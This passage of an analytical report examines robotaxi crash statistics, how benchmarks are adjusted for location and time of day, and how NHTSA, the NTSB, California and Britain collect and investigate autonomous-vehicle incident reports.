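Cruise's record shows why Waymo's can't represent the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues counted two reportable pedestrian crashes among Cruise's driverless cars, one more than Waymo had. Cruise had driven about five million miles when it stopped, a tenth of Waymo's distance in the study. At the study's human rate, a fleet driving that far would have had 0.4 such crashes. Cruise had far more than that, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would still have two or more about 7% of the time. Cruise also drove mostly in San Francisco, where a fair human benchmark would be higher than the study's.

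Jang compared the types of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have. This doesn't require mileage, so Jang could include every company that files federal reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for robotaxis than for human drivers. But this comparison can't replace a crash rate, because a company could have an ordinary mix of crashes and still have far too many.

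These studies all use American reports, and none includes Chinese operators. Hello's robotaxis drove 70,000 kilometres without an accident before the Zhuzhou crash, but that distance is too short to give a useful rate. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had only about 0.004 pedestrian crashes over the same distance.

### The effect of place

Robotaxis work mostly in busy parts of cities, where human drivers crash more often per mile. Comparing robotaxis with the average human driver across a whole region therefore makes them look worse than they are.

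Waymo corrects for this by weighting its benchmark by area. If its cars drive a tenth of their miles in one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood's human crash rate makes up a tenth of the benchmark. Waymo and IIHS also leave out motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile and where Waymo had driven little or not at all.

The estimated human crash rate depends heavily on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo's benchmark covers the streets where it drives, while the IIHS study covers a region that includes quiet suburbs. This difference in area probably also explains much of the gap between the two pedestrian benchmarks, since dense streets have more people on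 foot.

Adjusting for location can make a robotaxi's record look worse as well as better. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes a study of fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Comparison with the national average would therefore make a robotaxi look about three times too safe in Boston and about three times too dangerous in Memphis. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to compare its own fatal crash rate with these figures.

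### The effect of the hour

Waymo's cars also do more of their driving at night. Human drivers cover only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo says its share is about four times that. More drivers are drunk or tired at those hours.

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data from the company Inrix to measure how human crash rates vary by time of day and day of the week. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. The team calculated that if human drivers drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's fleet, their crash rate would be 1.41 to 1.71 times the ordinary human average, depending on the type of crash.

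The adjustment therefore moves the result in Waymo's favour. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the adjusted benchmark, with an interval of 77% to 88%. Without any adjustment for place or time, the reduction would still have been roughly 69% to 75%.

These figures cover injury crashes of every kind. The adjustment for pedestrian crashes alone might be larger or smaller, because at 2 a.m. there are more drunk drivers on the streets but fewer people walking. Waymo's comparison of seven pedestrian crashes against 93 adjusts for place but not for time.

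### The cars and the drivers in the benchmark

Robotaxis are fairly new cars, and many new cars brake automatically in an emergency. CleanTechnica argues that Waymo should therefore be compared with other recent models. Waymo cites a study that makes this comparison, though CleanTechnica saw no sign that Waymo had made one. The study, led by the insurer Swiss Re, covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. By those rounded figures, newer cars had around a fifth fewer injury claims. Reducing the pedestrian benchmark by a fifth would leave about 74 expected crashes, and Waymo would still have had about 91% fewer.

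About half of the Waymos in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often robotaxi and human-driven crashes cause an injury. This bias barely affects the pedestrian figures, because the person at risk is outside the car.

The average human crash rate is also a low standard, because it includes drivers who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human average does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also says there are no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

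*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, using company and state records. It covered only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Even at Waymo's high benchmark, human drivers would have had fewer than one pedestrian crash with injuries over that distance, so the comparison could not have shown much about pedestrians.

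### Why there is no rate for children near schools

The 93% reduction may not apply to the street outside a school, because much of Waymo's advantage comes from other times of day. Waymo estimates that it had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 127 million miles, and that 189 of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when schools are closed. At 8:30 a.m., the human drivers outside a school are mostly parents and commuters, and far fewer of them are drunk. Waymo's cars may still do better than those drivers, but probably by less than they do at night.

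Comparing robotaxis with human drivers on school streets would require at least three figures: how many children robotaxis hit there, how far robotaxis drive past schools at drop-off and pick-up, and how often human drivers hit children on the same streets at the same hours. Waymo does not separate children from adults in its published pedestrian count. It has not published a count of trips through school zones, though NHTSA has asked for one, and national figures on human drivers do not list crashes near schools separately.

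Even with the mileage, the number of collisions would be too small. The Santa Monica crash is one event, and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, shows how little one event reveals. Call the long-run expected number of collisions λ. The lowest plausible value is the one at which even a single collision would be a surprise, with a 2.5% chance of one or more:

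1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

The highest plausible value is the one at which so few collisions would be a surprise, with a 2.5% chance of none or one:

(1 + λ) · e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6

One observed collision is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number anywhere between about 0.03 and 5.6. The highest value is around 220 times the lowest. The range narrows only as events accumulate:

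| Collisions observed | Expected number, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |

If Waymo's cars drove 1% of their 271.3 million miles past schools at drop-off or pick-up, they covered about 2.7 million miles there. The 1% is a guess. With one collision over that distance, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 490,000 miles to one every 107 million. If the share were 0.1%, both distances would be a tenth as long.

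The human figure is just as uncertain. If a tenth of the 93 pedestrian crashes in Waymo's benchmark involved children, and a third of those happened near a school, as in the Toronto study, human drivers would have hit about three children near schools over Waymo's whole mileage. Waymo hit one, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would hit one or none almost a fifth of the time. The crash therefore doesn't suggest that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers near schools, and it is only weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

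The count of one may also be too low. Federal records showed one earlier case in which a Waymo made contact with a child. If that also happened near a school, the count would be two.

The Poisson calculation also assumes that collisions happen independently and at a steady rate. This is reasonable for thousands of separate human drivers, but less so for a fleet that runs the same software. A software release in August 2025 left most of Waymo's cars with the same fault around school buses within weeks. A similar fault in how the cars respond to children could cause several collisions in a short time, after years in which the record looked good. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the width of the intervals indicates.

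On the same guesses, Waymo would need about 490 million miles in total, with no further collision involving a child near a school, before the count would show that its cars have such collisions less often than human drivers. At four million miles a week, its fleet would take about a year from June 2026 to reach that total, and a single further collision would delay it by several months.

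## How these incidents are reported and investigated

Much of the public evidence about robotaxi crashes comes from forms the operators fill in themselves. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. NHTSA checks the reports for signs of a defect and can then open an investigation and demand far more information.

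### Which events a company must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system (ADS) was driving at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact. A company must report a crash within five calendar days if somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed towing.

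Reports of less serious crashes are due by the 15th of the following month. The company has to report these crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, or the robotaxi struck another vehicle or an object. The table shows how these rules apply to particular events.

| Event | Report required? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a child, who has minor injuries, as in Santa Monica | Yes, within five days |
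| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car and causes $500 of damage | Yes, the following month |
| Another driver bumps a waiting robotaxi and causes $500 of damage | No |
| A robotaxi stops suddenly and the cars behind it crash, as in Denver | Yes, if somebody alleges that its braking contributed and the crash is serious enough |
| A robotaxi stops short of a fallen toddler, as in Noe Valley | No |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | No |

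The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so the toddler and school bus incidents fall outside it. Read strictly, the definition also excludes a robotaxi nudging a child without hurting her. Teoh and colleagues judged most of the pedestrian contacts in the federal file too minor for a police report, which suggests that companies report light contact anyway.

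Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted it to cover more kinds of events. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. They would, but near misses could be especially useful for children near schools, where collisions are too rare to show whether a fleet is getting safer or more dangerous. A robotaxi already records its own braking and the positions of people around it, so a company could count emergency stops for pedestrians fairly cheaply. The count would be seriously flawed, though, because it would leave out anyone the software never detected, and a car that detected more people might look worse than one that detected fewer.

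The five days start when the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from an unconfirmed allegation, a customer complaint or a news story. Consumer Reports (2026) calls this a significant weakness because a company that collects little data from its cars may not hear of a crash for weeks. It cites Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. Ford's BlueCruise assists a human driver, who stays responsible for the car. The problem should be smaller for robotaxis because their operators monitor their fleets and would find it hard to miss a serious collision.

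A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's penalty for omitting the dragging of a pedestrian from its reports was $1.5 million, about 1% of that maximum.

### What the reports contain

The form records details such as the type of automation in use, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, the damage and the most serious injury alleged. It also includes a written account of what happened, called the narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports every month.

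Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. They must mark the exact words they want to withhold from the narrative and justify the request separately. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow, but in its comments on the order, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked the agency to stop them from redacting entire narratives. It also questioned why road names are missing, since other federal crash databases include them.

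The narrative is usually the only public account of how a crash happened, so these redactions matter more than the other two. Without it, a reader may know that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian at 11 mph but not whether the person stepped out from behind a truck or had been in plain view for five seconds. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law and would keep reviewing what companies withhold.

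The narrative may also affect which crashes NHTSA looks into. The agency expects about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year, 2,810 of them on the five-day schedule, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). It estimates that an analyst needs 15 minutes each for three quarters of all the reports it receives, including those on driver-assistance systems. In that time, an analyst has to rely heavily on the company's wording. Jang found narratives that did not mention an injury recorded elsewhere on the same form, so relying on them carries some risk. NHTSA says it also checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

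Other fields also contain errors. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies classified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems (ADS) or vice versa, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records.

### From a report to a recall

An NHTSA defect investigation can have two main stages. In a preliminary evaluation, the agency asks the company for data and works out how common the problem is and how dangerous it might be. If it remains concerned, it can move to an engineering analysis, which examines the suspected defect in more depth, often with tests. The agency can close the case at either stage. It can also ask for a recall, and if the company refuses, it can formally find a defect and order the recall.

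Companies often recall their software before NHTSA reaches that point. On 6 May 2026, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, another robotaxi developer, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all involving cars with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA received Avride's recall on 20 August, covering 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The process took three and a half months and apparently involved no engineering analysis.

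A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own fleet, so it can be quick and reach every car. NHTSA can use a recall query to investigate whether the update works, as it is now doing with Waymo's school bus fix.

The Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report the school bus incidents, because the cars had hit nobody. NHTSA's opening notice lists "Media Reports" as what prompted the investigation. If nobody had filmed the Waymo in Atlanta, NHTSA might have started asking about school buses much later. Once the investigation was open, the agency could require Waymo to disclose every similar incident it knew of.

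### How an NTSB inquiry differs

The NTSB's final report gives a probable cause and makes recommendations to particular organisations, such as the manufacturer, a regulator or the fleet's operator. Unlike NHTSA, the NTSB cannot order a recall. Koopman expects its final reports on robotaxis to take 12 to 24 months, and the Tempe investigation took about 20 months.

The NTSB tracks and publicly rates responses to its recommendations. Koopman lists six recommendations made since 2015 on vehicle automation and related technology for which the NTSB rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. In two of these, which resulted from the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars on public roads and to set up a process for evaluating the assessments.

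The NTSB's main advantage for outsiders is how much it publishes. Other companies could use its timeline of the Tempe crash to check whether their own software also discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. An NHTSA investigation can end in a recall that fixes one company's cars, but competitors may learn little from a recall notice of a few pages.

### The Santa Monica timeline

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened, Friday 23 January 2026. It filed the required report on Wednesday 28 January, the last day the order allowed, and NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation the same day. Waymo acknowledged the crash in a blog post late that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026).

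Before June 2025, Waymo would have had one day to file and ten days to send an update. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also says most companies contact it directly right after a particularly noteworthy crash.

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo contacted NHTSA at once, and NHTSA still took five days to open a case. But NHTSA's reporting order does not require an early call or specify what a company must disclose in one. A written report gives investigators the company's account to compare later with the video, and the criminal charge against Cruise resulted from its written report rather than its garbled video call. Allowing four extra days for the written report probably does little harm as long as companies keep calling early.

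The NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March, 39 days after the crash. Koopman's expected schedule would put the final report between early 2027 and early 2028. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation still appears to be open after more than ten months.

### Waymo's blank answers

In the meantime, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, and the public copy of Waymo's reply reproduces them. Besides the video and an account of how the cars map school zones and detect children, the agency asked for:

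- the number of times each car had driven through a school zone, and the number of pick-ups and drop-offs it had made in one
- every related complaint, lawsuit, injury report and police citation from the previous three years
- when a car had asked for remote assistance, where the remote agent was, and how long the connection delay was
- related software changes over the same three years, and any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days
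- Waymo's own assessment of the cause.

The space after each question is blank, presumably because Waymo asked NHTSA to treat its answers as confidential.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The video shows a nine-year-old being hit by a car, and the child's family has a strong interest in keeping it private. A full description of how the software classifies children would also let competitors benefit from research they did not pay for. The redactions do not hinder NHTSA's work, because its investigators can read everything.

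The case for keeping simple counts and dates confidential is much weaker. The number of school-zone trips might reveal something about Waymo's business, but the company already publishes its driverless mileage by city. Outsiders could use the trip count to see how much Waymo drives near schools, instead of guessing, and start to estimate how often its cars hit children there. The number of complaints would show whether people had seen similar behaviour before the crash. Parents in Santa Monica might reasonably want to know whether Waymo has changed how its cars drive past schools since January, and the dates of software changes would show this.

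Secrecy also makes it hard to check the regulator. If NHTSA closes the case without a recall, the public will have to trust that the withheld pages justified the decision. If it finds a defect, other robotaxi companies may not learn enough to look for the same one in their own software. The NTSB's final report may fill many of the gaps, but it may not come out until 2028, while Waymo's fleet continues to drive over 200 million miles a year.

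NHTSA already has a way to narrow confidentiality claims. In the Standing General Order, it announced in advance that it would publish all but three fields, and it gave companies no assurance of confidentiality for the fields it would publish. It relied on *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision on when commercial information counts as confidential. The agency could try the same approach with basic counts in defect investigations, though companies might challenge it in court.

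### California's rules

State regulators also collect information. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report any crash that causes a death, an injury or any property damage, according to IIHS. This includes minor crashes that the federal order no longer covers.

Crash reports do not cover robotaxis that break the law without hitting anything. Police in California could not easily ticket a driverless car, because a traffic ticket names a driver. The state passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to change this from July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). This gives the DMV a record of violations that no federal rule requires companies to report. But the record will be incomplete,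 because an officer has to notice the violation, and most of Austin's school bus cases were discovered through cameras.

The DMV can also act without proving a defect, because companies need its permits. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways after saying that three of the company's cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two federal recalls, one of them for driving in closed freeway lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety and said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries. The timing suggests that a state can use its permits to pressure a company sooner than a federal investigation does, though Waymo may already have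 been preparing the recalls.

NHTSA says a key aim of its policy on automated vehicles is to replace "an onerous patchwork" of state laws. In its *Public Comments* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation goes further and says it would support a national database that barred states and cities from requiring their own reports. The Alliance is a trade group that represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles.

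NHTSA says it cannot give state governments confidential details from crash reports. One set of forms would certainly be simpler, but a state that lost its own reporting rules would have to decide whether to let a company keep operating on its streets without seeing the parts of the reports the company had withheld. The association of state motor vehicle agencies supports extending the federal order and points out that its members deal with these vehicles every day, in crash investigations, on the roadside and in emergencies (AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*).

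### Britain's alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, not to assign blame. Their role resembles the NTSB's, but they will specialise in automated vehicles, while the NTSB covers every form of transport and investigates only a few road crashes.

The act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties in some cases where somebody later dies or is seriously injured. American prosecutors had to charge Cruise under a general law against false records. The British rules look stronger as written, but the government planned to bring the full system into force only in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

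### Proposals for better data

The Insurance Institute supports the Standing General Order but thinks NHTSA should redesign its database. Its most important request is for every company to report its mileage each month, by location. At present only Waymo publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. IIHS also wants NHTSA to:

- keep one up-to-date record for each crash, instead of several that may disagree
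- record whether the automation was driving at the moment of impact, and not merely at some point in the previous 30 seconds
- describe damage more exactly, since companies have used "minor damage" for what seemed to be anything from a scratched bumper to a broken rear windscreen
- separate remote driving from remote assistance, and define both.

The last change would help show when a human assisting the car contributed to a crash. It would not have captured the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin, because that car hit nobody.

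NHTSA decided in May 2026 to leave the order as it was. It says the order is an early warning system for defects and is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. Adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the work, and the agency can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation. It agreed to consider presenting the data in a more useful way.

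This defence is not fully convincing, because mileage data also helps to find defects. Ten pedestrian collisions in a year could be a good record for a fleet that drives 200 million miles but a very poor one for a fleet that drives two million. NHTSA cannot use mileage to decide which cases to open if it learns the mileage only after opening them.

The extra work should also be manageable. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage from several carmakers for a study of driver-assistance systems. The carmakers collected the data in different ways, including from readings taken when owners visited a dealer, but the results still agreed with earlier research. A robotaxi company has an easier task because it runs its own cars and can read their mileage at any time.

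Companies object mainly to the work the order already creates. NHTSA estimates that this work takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version, and costs about $2.4 million, or about $22,000 for each of an expected 110 companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the estimate is too low because its members have to examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it must be reported. Between 2018 and 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under an older rule.

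That objection is strongest for ordinary cars with driver assistance, which are now very common and which the companies do not operate. It has much less force for robotaxis. The group's other requests would affect them in different ways:

- It wants five business days to report instead of five calendar days. Waymo could then have filed its Santa Monica report on 30 January instead of 28 January, which would have made little difference.
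- It wants to drop ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. This should not affect collisions that injure pedestrians, but it would remove some minor ones in which a robotaxi misjudged its surroundings.
- It wants to count a crash only if the automation was on within the last 5 seconds, instead of 30. This would hardly matter for a car with nobody at the wheel, but it could hide cases in which a safety driver took over from a robotaxi that had already got into trouble.

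The group takes the five-second limit from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, not driverless cars. It also complains that the federal data mean little without the number of vehicles or miles driven. That criticism is fair, but it is also a good argument for the mileage reports that the Insurance Institute wants.

The order currently requires reporting until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would give everyone another chance to propose changes. The agency is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would begin by asking the public how to assess an ADS. The agency expects this to lead to repeatable tests of particular driving skills, as well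 as measures that track safety afterwards.

Koopman has suggested that such tests might include stopping for school buses, yielding at crosswalks, and obeying stop signs and red lights. He accepts that passing them would not prove a car safe, but says they would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall. Waymo traced its school bus defect to a software update it released after years of public service, so a company would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed the software, not just before launch.

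He also proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, under which a fleet that repeatedly broke serious traffic laws would have to stop operating or avoid certain places or times. This would suit the school bus violations, because the state could act before a child is hurt. Regulators would need the fleet's mileage to adjust the points for its size, since 3,000 cars will collect more points than one driver.
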